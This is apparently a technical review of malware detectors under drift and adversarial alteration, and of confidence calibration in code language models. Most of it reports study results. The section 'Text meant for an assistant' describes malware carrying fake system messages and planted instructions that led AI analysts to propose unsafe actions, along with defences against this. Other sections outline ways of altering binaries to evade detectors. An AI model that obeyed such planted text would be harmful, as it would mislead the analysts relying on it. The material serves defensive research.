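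The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with badly scaled probabilities can still have useful p-values. But if the nonconformity score comes from softmax and a new family gets a high softmax probability, its files will also have high p-values. Yang and colleagues set up Transcend to use softmax probabilities, which may be why it averaged only 0.80 in their test on hidden families.

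The original Transcend was also slow, because it compared every training example with all the others. Transcendent has two faster versions. One sets aside part of the training data for the comparison, and the other divides the data into several parts and sets aside each in turn.

### Thirty months of Android apps

CADE and Transcendent both assume that files which look unfamiliar are the ones a detector gets wrong. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested this assumption over a long period in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, using a framework called AURORA. The current version of the paper, first posted in May 2025, covers ten Android detectors and four configurations of Transcendent. Two of the detectors, CADE and HCC, are each tested with two confidence scores, which brings the total to 16 combinations.

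The main dataset, Hypercube, has 224,965 apps, about a tenth of them malicious. The researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2021, then tested them month by month on apps from the next three years. Each month, after a detector had labelled the new apps, the researchers trained it on the correct labels for 400 of them, mostly those it was least certain about. Real analysts are under much more pressure. The paper cites the security company Kaspersky, which counted 815,735 new malicious Android installation packages in 2025.

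The first six months served only to set thresholds, leaving 30 test months, from July 2022 to December 2024. The table shows some of the results. "Excess risk" is the error rate among accepted apps, averaged over all levels of coverage, minus the same average for a perfect ranking of the same answers. The last column shows how F1 changed when the detector abstained on roughly the 400 least certain apps each month.

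| Detector | F1 | Excess risk, points | Share of errors among the 400 least certain apps | Change in F1 from declining, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.4 | 30.6% | +0.1 |
| RAMDA | 41.5% | 6.2 | 30.1% | −7.3 |
| HCC, softmax | 39.1% | 5.4 | 27.4% | −13.3 |
| HCC, own score | 39.1% | 7.1 | 17.2% | +4.1 |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.5 | 30.3% | −7.4 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 38.4% | 4.7 | 26.7% | +7.0 |
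| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.2 | 18.0% | +4.2 |
| Random forest | 37.8% | 5.0 | 29.6% | −13.0 |
| Drebin | 30.4% | 5.2 | 29.7% | −7.3 |
| Drebin with Transcendent | 32.2% | 5.2 | 27.2% | +6.1 |

DRMD had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, had the best confidence ranking. Herzog and colleagues repeated the test with 50, 100 and 200 labels a month, and the detector with the highest F1 never had the best confidence ranking. On two older datasets, though, DeepDrebin with or without Transcendent led on both measures.

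Even the better rankings put no more than 31% of the errors among the 400 least certain apps each month. Those 400 made up 11.7% of the apps in an average month, so picking 400 at random would have caught 11.7% of the errors. Among the 1% of apps DRMD was most confident about, it was wrong on 13%, while the typical error rate over all apps was 8.1%.

CADE's ranking was partly backwards. Among the 1% of apps closest to its training data, 16.8% of the labels were wrong, compared with 8.1% for apps chosen at random. The error rate fell to 8.1% only when CADE accepted about 35% of all apps. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues built CADE to detect new families, while here it had to rank the mistakes of a detector that separates malicious apps from benign ones. A malicious app that closely resembles benign ones lies near the benign centre, so it looks familiar and gets the wrong label.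 *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) makes the related criticism that CADE's autoencoder is separate from the classifier it monitors, so it may ignore the patterns the classifier relies on.

The rankings also got worse with time. For 13 of the 16 combinations, the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones declined over the 30 months. From the first six months to the last six, it fell from 0.72 to 0.65 for DeepDrebin and from 0.62 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, for HCC's own score. Adding Transcendent sped up the decline. On another dataset, AndroZoo, DeepDrebin's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46 with 50 labels a month, even though its F1 rose steadily.

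### Why declining to answer can lower F1

Nine of the 16 combinations had a lower F1 on the apps they accepted than on all apps, even though each caught more errors than chance would. This happened because F1 ignores benign apps that a detector correctly passes.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 apps, 100 are malicious. A detector finds 50 of these, misses the other 50 and wrongly flags 30 benign apps, for an F1 of 0.56. The 100 apps it is least certain about consist of 30 correct detections, 15 false alarms, 5 missed malicious apps and 50 benign apps it correctly passed. Setting these 100 aside removes a quarter of the errors and lowers the error rate from 8.0% to 6.7%. But only 20 of the 100 malicious apps are then both accepted and correctly detected, and F1 drops to 0.40.

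Whether this matters depends on what happens to the apps set aside. If an analyst labels all 100 correctly, the detector and analyst together reach an F1 of 0.65. Herzog and colleagues didn't measure such combined results. Their figures show only how declining affects the answers that nobody checks, so they don't show that declining is useless.

All four versions of Transcendent gained between 6.0 and 7.0 points, and the way p-values work probably explains much of the gain. Malware is rare in the training data, so a detector's confidence tends to be lower for "malicious" labels than for "benign" ones, and a single confidence threshold will remove many correct detections. Transcendent compares each app only with others of the predicted class. On unchanged data, a p-value below 0.1 would be about equally common in both classes, so declining apps with low p-values doesn't mainly remove detections.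 Herzog and colleagues replaced Transcendent's usual thresholds, which are set using labelled data, with one based only on the number of apps to decline, so the gain didn't come from the usual thresholds.

The number of declined apps was hard to control. Every month, the researchers reset the threshold to the level that would have declined 400 apps in each of the previous six months. HCC with its own score still declined 16.2% of apps, well above the intended 11.7%. CADE with softmax confidence declined 23.6%, while most of the others declined too few.

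### Why F1 fell on one dataset and not on others

On Hypercube, every detector's F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. Five of the methods also ran on three older datasets, with very different results.

| Dataset | Highest F1, 400 labels a month | Monthly change in F1 with any number of labels, points |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 43.5% | −1.6 to −0.8 |
| Transcendent | 89.9% | −0.6 to +0.1 |
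| APIGraph | 92.9% | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| AndroZoo | 84.5% | mostly rising |

Herzog and colleagues point out that the training procedures differed, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, because on Hypercube Drebin learned from all the labels collected up to that point and still lost 1.3 points a month.

The way researchers gathered the apps seems a better explanation. Hypercube takes its benign and malicious apps from a single market and dates them by when they were published. When the two classes come from different sources, a detector can learn to tell the sources apart, and this may keep working for years even as the malware changes. F1 would then stay high, as it did on the older datasets. Hypercube also counts an app as malicious if as few as two antivirus scanners flag it, which lets in borderline cases. These would help explain the low scores, but they would explain a steady decline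 only if they became more common over time.

Android malware may also have changed faster between 2022 and 2024 than in earlier years. The study didn't test any of these explanations. Someone could test them by rebuilding one of the older datasets under Hypercube's rules and running the same detectors on it.

### Calibration on a missing type of malware

AURORA measures how well confidence ranks the answers, but not whether it matches the accuracy. Zhu, Ding and colleagues measured both in *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift* (September 2026). They used a small neural network that reads a graph of which functions in an Android app call which others. The data had benign apps and four types of malware: trojans, downloaders, adware and a related type called addisplay. They left out one malware type at a time, trained on the rest, and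 tested on 200 benign apps and 200 apps of the missing type.

Accuracy on the missing type averaged 57.7%. The AUROC for using confidence to tell wrong answers from right ones was 0.49, about the same as guessing. The log loss was 0.763, compared with 0.503 on familiar types. Giving every app a probability of 50% would have scored better, with a log loss of 0.693.

The researchers then tried to correct the detector's confidence using extra apps of the familiar types. Temperature scaling divides the detector's score by a fitted constant, and Platt scaling also shifts it. Two further corrections used properties of the graph. One used its size and general shape, and the other used those and how its functions cluster together.

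| Correction | Log loss, familiar types | Log loss, missing type | Accuracy, missing type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 | 0.763 | 57.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.503 | 0.789 | 57.7% |
| Platt scaling | 0.457 | 0.815 | 48.5% |
| Platt with graph shape | 0.434 | 0.929 | 45.9% |
| Platt with graph shape and clusters | 0.463 | 1.066 | 48.4% |

Every correction made the results worse on the missing type. The correction that worked best on familiar malware, which used the graph's shape, raised the log loss on the missing type by more than a fifth. Malware made up 75% of the data used to fit the corrections but only 50% of this test, which could have been part of the problem. However, when Zhu and colleagues restored the share to 75%, the log loss with the same correction was still 0.908.

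They also tried a safeguard that ignored the cluster information whenever an app's clusters looked unlike those in the fitting data. This lowered the log loss from 1.066 to 0.952, still well above the log loss with no correction.

The results behind the averages differed widely by type. With the graph-shape correction, the detector was wrong with at least 90% confidence on about 79 of 400 apps when the missing type was addisplay, but on fewer than three when it was adware. Four types are too few to say which result is more common. The detector was also a weak one that was given only the number of calls each function made and received, and a better detector might have had more information to use.

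### New families and evolved ones

A detector can still choose the right label when a known family changes, but not when the family is new. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) tests both cases on Windows malware. Like CADE, its method compresses each file and measures its distance from known groups, but it lets a family have several groups, each with its own centre and cut-off.

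The detector was trained on 500 files from each of eight malware families and had an average F1 of 0.97 on other files from the same period. It was then tested on 4,000 later files from those families and 4,000 files from eight new ones.

| | Later versions of known families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unfamiliar | 1,277 (32%) | 3,366 (84%) |
| Accepted | 2,723 | 634 |
| Accepted with the wrong family | 157 (6%) | 634 (100%) |

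If files from known and new families arrived in equal numbers, 24% of the accepted labels would be wrong, and the new families would cause four fifths of those errors. The 6% error rate for known families is an average. FARM accepted 245 later files from the simda family and named the wrong family for 104 of them, but it made no mistakes on three other families that had hardly changed. Flagging also withheld correct labels, since FARM's best guess would have been right for 690 of the 1,277 later files it flagged.

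One new family, vobfus, accounts for most of the failures. FARM flagged only 20% of vobfus files. Vobfus often installs other malware, including fareit and zbot, which were both in the training data. When Guldemir and colleagues removed one of these from training, the vobfus files clustered around the other. Vobfus formed its own group only when they removed both. Adding families to the training data can therefore make a related new family harder to notice.

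On the same new families, CADE caught more of the unfamiliar files than FARM (96% recall against 84%) but raised many more false alarms (64% precision against 84%).

FARM can also learn from the files it flags. Once ten flagged files form a tight group, it adds the group's centre as a new family, or as a new version of an old one. This gave an average F1 of 0.85 on the new families, and full retraining with at least 100 flagged files raised it to 0.94. For vobfus, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.99. These tests used equal numbers of files per family and no benign programs. They also left out packed malware, which hides its code by compressing or encrypting it, so real files would be harder to classify.

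### Language models that read malware

The detectors discussed so far use fixed lists of features. A language model can instead describe what the decompiled code does, which might work better on new families because it doesn't require training examples from related ones.

Microsoft's Project Ire, announced in August 2025, is an agent that examines a file with decompilers and other tools and writes a report explaining its verdict. Microsoft reported a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83 on publicly available Windows drivers, some known to be malicious and the others from Windows Update. A second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify, all created after the agent's language models had finished training. Precision was 0.89 but recall was only 0.26, so the agent missed about three quarters of the malware.

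The files in the second set were newer than those in the first, and they were also files that other systems couldn't handle, so the fall in recall can't be attributed to time alone. Precision also depends on the share of files that are malicious. Microsoft's figures, together with a false positive rate of 4%, imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious. If only a tenth had been, the same agent's precision would have been about 42%.

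Smaller models also tend to miss malware. In *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, Efe and Raina (2026) asked five of them whether each of 100 decompiled programs was malicious. Half were. The table shows the models' F1 scores with pseudo-C from Ghidra, from RetDec (another decompiler), and from both together.

| Model | Ghidra | RetDec | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 92.5% |
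| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 81.0% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75.0% | 73.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.8% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 35B | 79.5% | 66.7% | 78.0% |

The program was the same in each column, so changing only the decompiler could move the score by more than ten points. Efe and Raina attribute the gain from using both decompilers to behaviour that one shows more clearly than the other. They also told the model to answer "malicious" if either version gave convincing evidence. This instruction may have contributed to the gain, since it would raise recall in any case.

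The test provides little evidence about how the models handle new malware. The malicious half included well-known programs such as Mirai and MyDoom, which could have been in the models' training data. The benign half consisted of utilities written for the study, so the models may also have used differences in style to tell the two halves apart.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, running nine from the Claude and GPT-5 families as agents on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent must work out a secret text hidden in a program. On the hard puzzles, the agents usually recovered the program's structure but failed to understand what its code did. Few of these attempts succeeded with a larger budget or more reasoning effort. The models could also recite some of the answers from one puzzle collection without seeing the programs, though most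 solutions survived renaming and rewording. The puzzles aren't malware, but malware analysis needs the same kind of understanding.

Efe and Raina used only the models' yes-or-no answers, not their probabilities, so we can't tell from their study whether the models were less certain about the malware they missed. Instead of probabilities, they suggest comparing a model's verdicts on the two decompiled versions of a program. If the verdicts differ, the program is worth checking again. If they agree, that is weaker evidence that they are right, because a model can miss the same behaviour in both versions.

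## Binaries altered to mislead a model

A new compiler may confuse a code-analysis model by accident. Someone who wants to hide malware can do it on purpose, by trying many versions of a program and keeping one that the model gets wrong. If *A*(*x*) is the set of programs that behave exactly like *x*, this person is looking for

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ \ell\big(f(x'),y\big),$$

where *f*(*x*′) is the model's answer, *y* is the correct one, and *ℓ* measures how wrong the answer is.

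A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to this worst case. If a detector misses 5% of the possible versions of a malicious program, someone who makes 20 random versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, and with 100 versions the chance is over 99%. Springer and colleagues' random padding was a milder test, because they didn't choose the bytes to fool any particular model.

### Kinds of alteration

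Most of the alterations that researchers have tested fall into four groups.

- Rewriting instructions: replacing them with equivalent ones, using different registers, or changing their order where this makes no difference.
- Moving blocks: storing parts of a function in a different order but running them in the original one.
- Adding code: inserting instructions that never run or whose effects cancel out.
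- Obfuscating control flow: adding false branches, or replacing loops and branches with one large switch, which is called flattening.

A newer kind leaves the instructions alone and adds text for a language model to read.

### Six function-matching models

*Fool Me If You Can* (Kim et al., 2026) applied eight such transformations to 620 Linux programs, producing 9,565 altered versions, and tested whether six models still matched the altered functions with the originals. The table shows recall before and after two of the alterations.

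| Model | Main input | Instructions rewritten | Blocks moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | graph of jumps | 94.3% → 56.4% | 95.2% → 90.7% |
| Gemini | graph of jumps | 88.6% → 55.4% | 90.5% → 85.7% |
| Asm2Vec | random paths through the function | 81.9% → 73.3% | 69.8% → 68.7% |
| SAFE | instructions in order | 78.2% → 50.9% | 76.2% → 69.5% |
| Trex | instructions and short traces | 90.5% → 83.1% | 89.7% → 86.1% |
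| BinShot | instructions in order | 95.3% → 27.1% | 97.2% → 3.6% |

BinShot had the highest recall before each alteration and the lowest afterwards, so its good results on ordinary code gave no warning.

Trex and Asm2Vec lost the least performance. Trex learned from execution traces, in which equivalent instructions leave the same values. Asm2Vec follows jumps along random paths through the code, so where a block is stored matters little. Uhm and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to these features, which they call dynamic, although Asm2Vec never runs the code. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the traces or paths from the models. Asm2Vec's score also had less room to fall because it started lower, particularly in the second test.

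Models that rely on jumps do worse when the alteration changes the jumps. Three techniques from Obfuscator-LLVM, used together, cut recall from 95.2% to 27.2% for Genius, from 90.5% to 18.3% for Gemini and from 78.8% to 39.3% for Asm2Vec. BinShot, which ignores the graph of jumps, was affected relatively little. Inserting instructions that cancel each other out barely affected Genius and Gemini, whose graphs stayed the same, but sharply reduced recall for Asm2Vec, SAFE and BinShot.

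### Provoking false matches

Making a model match two unrelated functions is harder than making it miss a true match. Uhm and colleagues did this to BinShot by adding instructions that never run, which they chose using BinShot's own scores. They tried to make 10,366 functions match each of ten unrelated target functions. With at most 20 added instructions, the success rate averaged 79% and ranged from 61.1% to 98.3%, depending on the target. With up to 100, it was at least 98.9% for all ten targets.

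The same altered functions worked less well on models they weren't designed for. Trex, a transformer like BinShot, wrongly accepted 14% of the pairs on average, while Genius accepted 3%.

In *Attacking the First-Principle*, Sauger, Marion and colleagues (2026) altered functions so that both their structure and their mix of instructions resembled those of a chosen target function. They needed no access to a model to do this. An attempt counted as a success only if a model matched the altered function with the target and no longer matched it with the original. Across about 10,000 altered functions and eight models, the success rate averaged 40%, ranging from 25% for HermesSim to 74% for Zeek. HermesSim scored perfectly on obfuscated code in Fan and colleagues' tests, but that evidently didn't make it resistant to imitation.

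When Sauger and colleagues altered functions to copy both the structure and the instruction mix of a target function, AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.42 for HermesSim and from 0.85 to 0.10 for Zeek. A value below 0.5 means that the altered functions tended to look more similar to their targets than to their originals. When they copied only the structure, HermesSim's AUROC was still 0.94, and when they copied only the instruction mix, it was 0.66. Ordinary obfuscation hid functions from the models but almost never made the functions match a chosen target.

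The researchers also altered 60 functions with known vulnerabilities to imitate their patched versions. Between 24% and 35% passed as patched, depending on the model. For some models, this test is weak evidence of the attack's effect. Zeek's AUROC, for example, was only 0.56 before any alteration, where 0.5 is chance. But HermesSim's fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

### Hiding function starts

In *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues (2023) altered programs by inserting four bytes after each function, where they never run. Ordinary do-nothing instructions there hardly affected the function detectors XDA and DeepDi. But bytes chosen to mislead the detectors reduced DeepDi's median F1 to well below 25% at all three optimization settings tested. In one library, DeepDi found 4 of 6,679 functions. XDA's score also fell sharply, though less on unoptimized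 code. IDA Pro was almost unaffected.

The search for misleading bytes started from the detectors' mistakes on ordinary programs. For example, one harmless instruction had caused DeepDi to report more than 3,000 false function starts in one program. An attacker can therefore use such mistakes to find ways to mislead a model.

### Training on altered code

Bundt and colleagues tried the obvious defence, adding altered programs to XDA's training data. The table shows F1 on altered programs and on unaltered ones built with a compiler security feature.

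| XDA's training data | Altered programs | Unaltered programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 19.8% | 92.4% |
| The same, plus programs with do-nothing instructions added | 33.8% | 93.5% |
| The same, plus altered programs | 93.8% | 81.0% |

The defence worked against the alterations in the training data but lowered the model's score on unaltered programs by 12.5 points. When the researchers repeated their search against the retrained model, F1 still fell to 48.8%. Misleading sequences of three or eight bytes lowered it to about 43%.

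Sauger and colleagues retrained three matching models, with mixed results. They counted an imitation as successful if the target appeared among the top ten search results and the original didn't. Retraining cut the success rate from 39% to 5% for GMN, from 65% to 41% for Zeek and from 18% to 10% for HermesSim. HermesSim became much better at finding the original, but the target still appeared in the top ten about as often as before. It is unclear how much retraining hurt the models' overall performance, because the paper reports that Zeek's AUROC fell by 0.56, which is impossible if it started at 0.10.

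### Language models and obfuscated code

Language models can also try to undo the alterations. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) gave models pseudo-C from programs obfuscated with one to six transformations and asked them to restore it. The models it tested are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

The main score measures how similar in meaning the output is to the unobfuscated pseudo-C, without running the code. It combines the similarity of their embeddings with the overlap in their inputs, global variables, function calls and return values.

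| Model | One transformation | Six combined |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDEOB, trained to undo obfuscation | 78.2% | 58.3% |
| ReCopilot, trained on other binary-analysis tasks | 74.2% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model | 69.7% | 62.9% |

Code obfuscated with one transformation scored 71.7% for similarity to the original before any model processed it, and DeepSeek-R1 lowered that score slightly on average. ChatDEOB raised it, but most of the gain came from code altered by one particular transformation, which splits simple assignments into several steps. When six transformations were applied, specialized training helped less than general reasoning.

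On code with false branches, DeepSeek-R1 cut the estimated reading effort from about 196,000 to 72,000, below the 77,500 of the unobfuscated code. But the similarity score fell from 71.0% to 69.4%, so some of the meaning may have been lost. An analyst would see short, clean code with no sign of this, and could think the model had succeeded.

The researchers tested four instruction sets (x86, x86-64, ARM and MIPS) and four optimization levels, but only with two models and one transformation at a time. CodeLlama did noticeably worse on ARM than on x86-64, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.3% on ARM. Higher optimization generally worsened both models' results. At level O3 on ARM, the estimated effort of reading the output was about 271,000 for DeepSeek-R1 and 312,000 for CodeLlama.

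### Text meant for an assistant

A language-model assistant also reads the text stored in a binary, and whoever made the binary controls that text. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites reports from three security companies of malware containing text apparently aimed at AI analysis. One macOS program contained fake system messages intended to steer an assistant away from examining it.

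Santos-Grueiro tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 harmless programs written for the study. When the programs contained misleading text, the models proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases. They never did so with the clean versions. Presenting the program's text strictly as data reduced the number to 15. The text still influenced the models in those cases, but a separate check outside the model refused all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst.

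These rates do not hold in every setup. In another test where the same two models could use analysis tools, neither proposed the planted action in any of 32 sessions. A broader study of four models found no clear average effect with an unprotected interface.

Misleading text planted in a binary can also look like evidence. If three tools report the same text, it seems to have three sources. In tests on 16 further programs, a rule that counted each tool's report separately accepted the false claim in all 32 cases, but never accepted it with reports from only one tool. Grouping reports by their origin in the binary removed all 32 errors and kept all 32 properly supported claims. This requires the system to record where each observation came from, and it can't detect connections that weren't recorded.

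### Whether confidence falls

The clearest evidence on model confidence comes from Android malware detection. In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) tested four detectors with six ways of producing confidence scores. On apps from a different source than the training data, DeepDrebin's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.0%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.006 to 0.359. The ordinary detectors classified many of these apps with complete certainty. With better methods of estimating uncertainty, the best version of DeepDrebin reached 82.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.210.

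Li and colleagues found that altering malware to evade detection could make the methods useless, and that uncertainty was not an effective way to identify the altered apps.

The other five studies didn't measure whether confidence fell with accuracy. Sauger and colleagues' AUROC values below 0.5 show that similarity scores could be higher for the wrong function than for the right one. BinShot may have been less confident in its false matches, because Uhm and colleagues stopped adding instructions once the score passed the threshold for a match. A stricter threshold might reject many of these matches, but someone who knew about it could keep adding instructions for longer.

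A separate detector of unfamiliar inputs has a similar weakness. CADE, for example, flags a file only if it lies far from the centre of every known group. An attacker can deliberately create concept shift by altering a malicious file until it lies close to the benign centre, and CADE will then treat it as an ordinary benign file.

The altered file still has to do what it did before, so a detector that uses other evidence might notice it. Sauger and colleagues suggest looking for conflicts between a program's structure and its behaviour, but they didn't test this. Bundt and colleagues concede that their unused bytes would probably be easy to find and remove, but expect a determined attacker could disguise them.

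## Confidence scores of code language models when the language or benchmark changes

A language model that writes or judges a program has no single number that serves as its confidence, unlike a malware classifier. Researchers have to derive one, and different methods can give very different scores for the same program.

### Ways to read a language model's confidence

Five methods are common.

- Token probabilities. The researcher averages or multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. For a function of 40 tokens that each have a probability of 0.95, the average is 0.95 but the product is only 0.13.
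- The probability of "yes". The researcher shows the model its own code, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "yes" or "true".
- A stated percentage. The model writes a number such as "85%". It produces this number as text, so the number needn't match any of its token probabilities.
- Agreement between samples. The model solves the same problem several times. Similar solutions suggest that it is sure of its approach.
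- A probe. This is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading or writing code, and predicts whether the code is right. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can fail on unfamiliar code even when the language model copes.

Token probabilities show how predictable the text is, and a faulty line such as `i <= count` in `sum_array` can be very predictable.

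### An early measurement

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on completing lines in real Python projects, writing short Python functions and repairing one-line bugs. Among line completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the project's tests.

The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-3.5 on four sets of tasks, ordered by how often its answers passed the tests. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems.

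| Confidence measure | Java repairs (19% right) | Line completion (33%) | HumanEval (65%) | MBPP (72%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Stated percentage | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The average token probability and the model's stated percentage confidence look well calibrated only on tasks where the model is usually right, probably because both are high on nearly every task. The product of the token probabilities is far too low for whole functions, because they are long, even though most of them work. A measure chosen for its low expected calibration error (ECE) on MBPP would be badly overconfident on line completion.

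A constant guess at the model's average accuracy has an ECE of about zero, so Spiess and colleagues also compared each measure's Brier score with that of such a guess. If a share *p* of the answers is right, the constant guess has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), and the skill score is

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier}}{p(1-p)}.$$

A measure scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than a constant guess. Without correction, none scored above about 0.05.

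When the researchers showed GPT-3.5 five similar completions, each marked right or wrong, before asking for "true" or "false", its skill score on line completion rose from −0.15 to 0.08. Five random completions lowered it to −0.29. A correction fitted to known answers also helped, but didn't carry over well to other tasks. On the function-writing tasks, a correction fitted on line completion gave an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.54, compared with 0.08 for one fitted on those tasks.

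### What calibration leaves out

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang asked whether better calibration helps a user decide which answers to accept. They trained seven models, ranging in size from CodeBERT to 7 billion parameters, to detect vulnerable C functions and to sort C and C++ contest programs by the kind of fault they contain. They drew the test programs from the same collections as the training programs, so the study doesn't test a change of language or benchmark, and the problems it found occur without one.

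None of the 13 confidence signals compared was reliable for every model and both tasks. The signals included the highest class probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and disagreement between separately trained copies of a model. For CodeBERT's vulnerability predictions, several signals were almost equally good at choosing which answers to reject, yet their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12% to more than 35%.

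On the contest programs, a correction reduced one signal's ECE to below 1%, but the signal remained clearly worse than others for choosing which answers to reject. A correction can produce a low ECE by moving nearly all scores close to the model's average accuracy.

ECE also gives an error at 95% confidence no more weight than one at 55%, although a user is much more likely to act on the first. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend setting a limit on errors among accepted answers, then checking on separate data how many answers a model can give within that limit.

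### Harder benchmarks

The same two researchers, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), then studied code generation in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the Python benchmarks HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. HumanEval+ tasks require short functions, while BigCodeBench tasks have more complex instructions and make heavy use of programming libraries. The table shows how many programs passed and the average token probability.

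| Model | Passed, HumanEval+ | Probability, failing programs | Passed, BigCodeBench | Probability, passing programs | Probability, failing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder | 78.0% | 0.948 | 23.8% | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 70.1% | 0.943 | 20.6% | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.3% | 0.935 | 8.2% | 0.897 | 0.920 |
| CodeLlama | 34.1% | 0.956 | 6.5% | 0.943 | 0.956 |

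OpenCoder's success rate fell by 54 percentage points, but its token probabilities hardly changed. On BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama were more confident in their failing programs than in their passing ones. All the programs in each model's top 10% by confidence failed. Even the least predictable tenth of CodeLlama's tokens had a higher average probability in failing programs (0.73) than in passing ones (0.60).

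One possible reason is that some failing programs were repetitive or followed a very common pattern, which would make their tokens easy to predict. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and the models may have seen many Python programs that use libraries in training, so these results may not show how the models behave on unfamiliar code.

Training a model to follow instructions can raise its confidence without making that confidence more informative. On MBPP+, this training raised the average token probability of OpenCoder's failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92, and that of its passing programs by a similar amount. The AUROC for telling the two apart by this probability stayed close to 0.5.

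The confidence percentages that models state have also failed to adjust to harder tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three models how likely their code was to be secure. An answer counted as secure only if it passed the functional tests and resisted a known attack. The study used two benchmarks, one with self-contained Python tasks and one in which the model must repair a vulnerability in a real project written in C, Java, PHP or Python.

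| Model | ECE, self-contained Python | ECE, real projects, all languages | ECE, real projects, Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) grew just as much in Python, so the new languages can't be the main cause. Many repairs failed because the changed project no longer compiled. In a separate analysis, Siddiq and colleagues attribute between 45% and 82% of the increase to these failures. Among repairs that did compile, ECE was still about 0.5.

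Agreement between samples seemed almost perfectly calibrated on the self-contained tasks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero. But agreement was measured as the share of a model's 20 solutions that passed the tests. A user wouldn't have the correct answers needed to calculate this, so the result is no evidence that agreement works in practice.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on mostly multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by a wider margin in languages where they did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. This needn't mean that the models judge themselves differently in rare languages. A model that always claimed 80% confidence would be overconfident by 10 points in a language where it was 70% accurate and by 40 points where it was 40% accurate.

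### Moving a probe to another language

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, changed the programming language while keeping the problems the same. They had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten solutions to each problem. Each model then read its own solutions one at a time and, without reasoning first, answered "yes" or "no" to whether each was correct. Tests determined which solutions were actually correct.

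The researchers used 454 contest problems in Python, C++ and Java. They trained predictors on solutions in one language and tested them on solutions to different problems in another. Both language models could write all three languages, so the test language was new only to the predictors.

The table shows AUROC, averaged over the languages, for predicting whether a program passes its tests. LAT (linear artificial tomography) finds the main direction in which a model's activations differ between passing and failing solutions to the same problem.

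| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |

On familiar languages, the probe performed far better than the plain probability of "yes". In a new language, its lead shrank from 0.119 to 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder, which is no longer statistically significant, and from 0.163 to 0.002 for gpt-oss. The plain probability performed about as well as before, as one might expect, since almost nothing in it is fitted to a particular language.

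AUROC measures only ranking, so these figures do not show that either model was overconfident. The models' yes-or-no answers give a rough hint about the direction of their errors. On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder was too generous, accepting 72% of its programs when only 40% passed. On LiveCodeBench, the collection the contest problems came from, gpt-oss was too strict, accepting only 45% of its programs when 80% passed.

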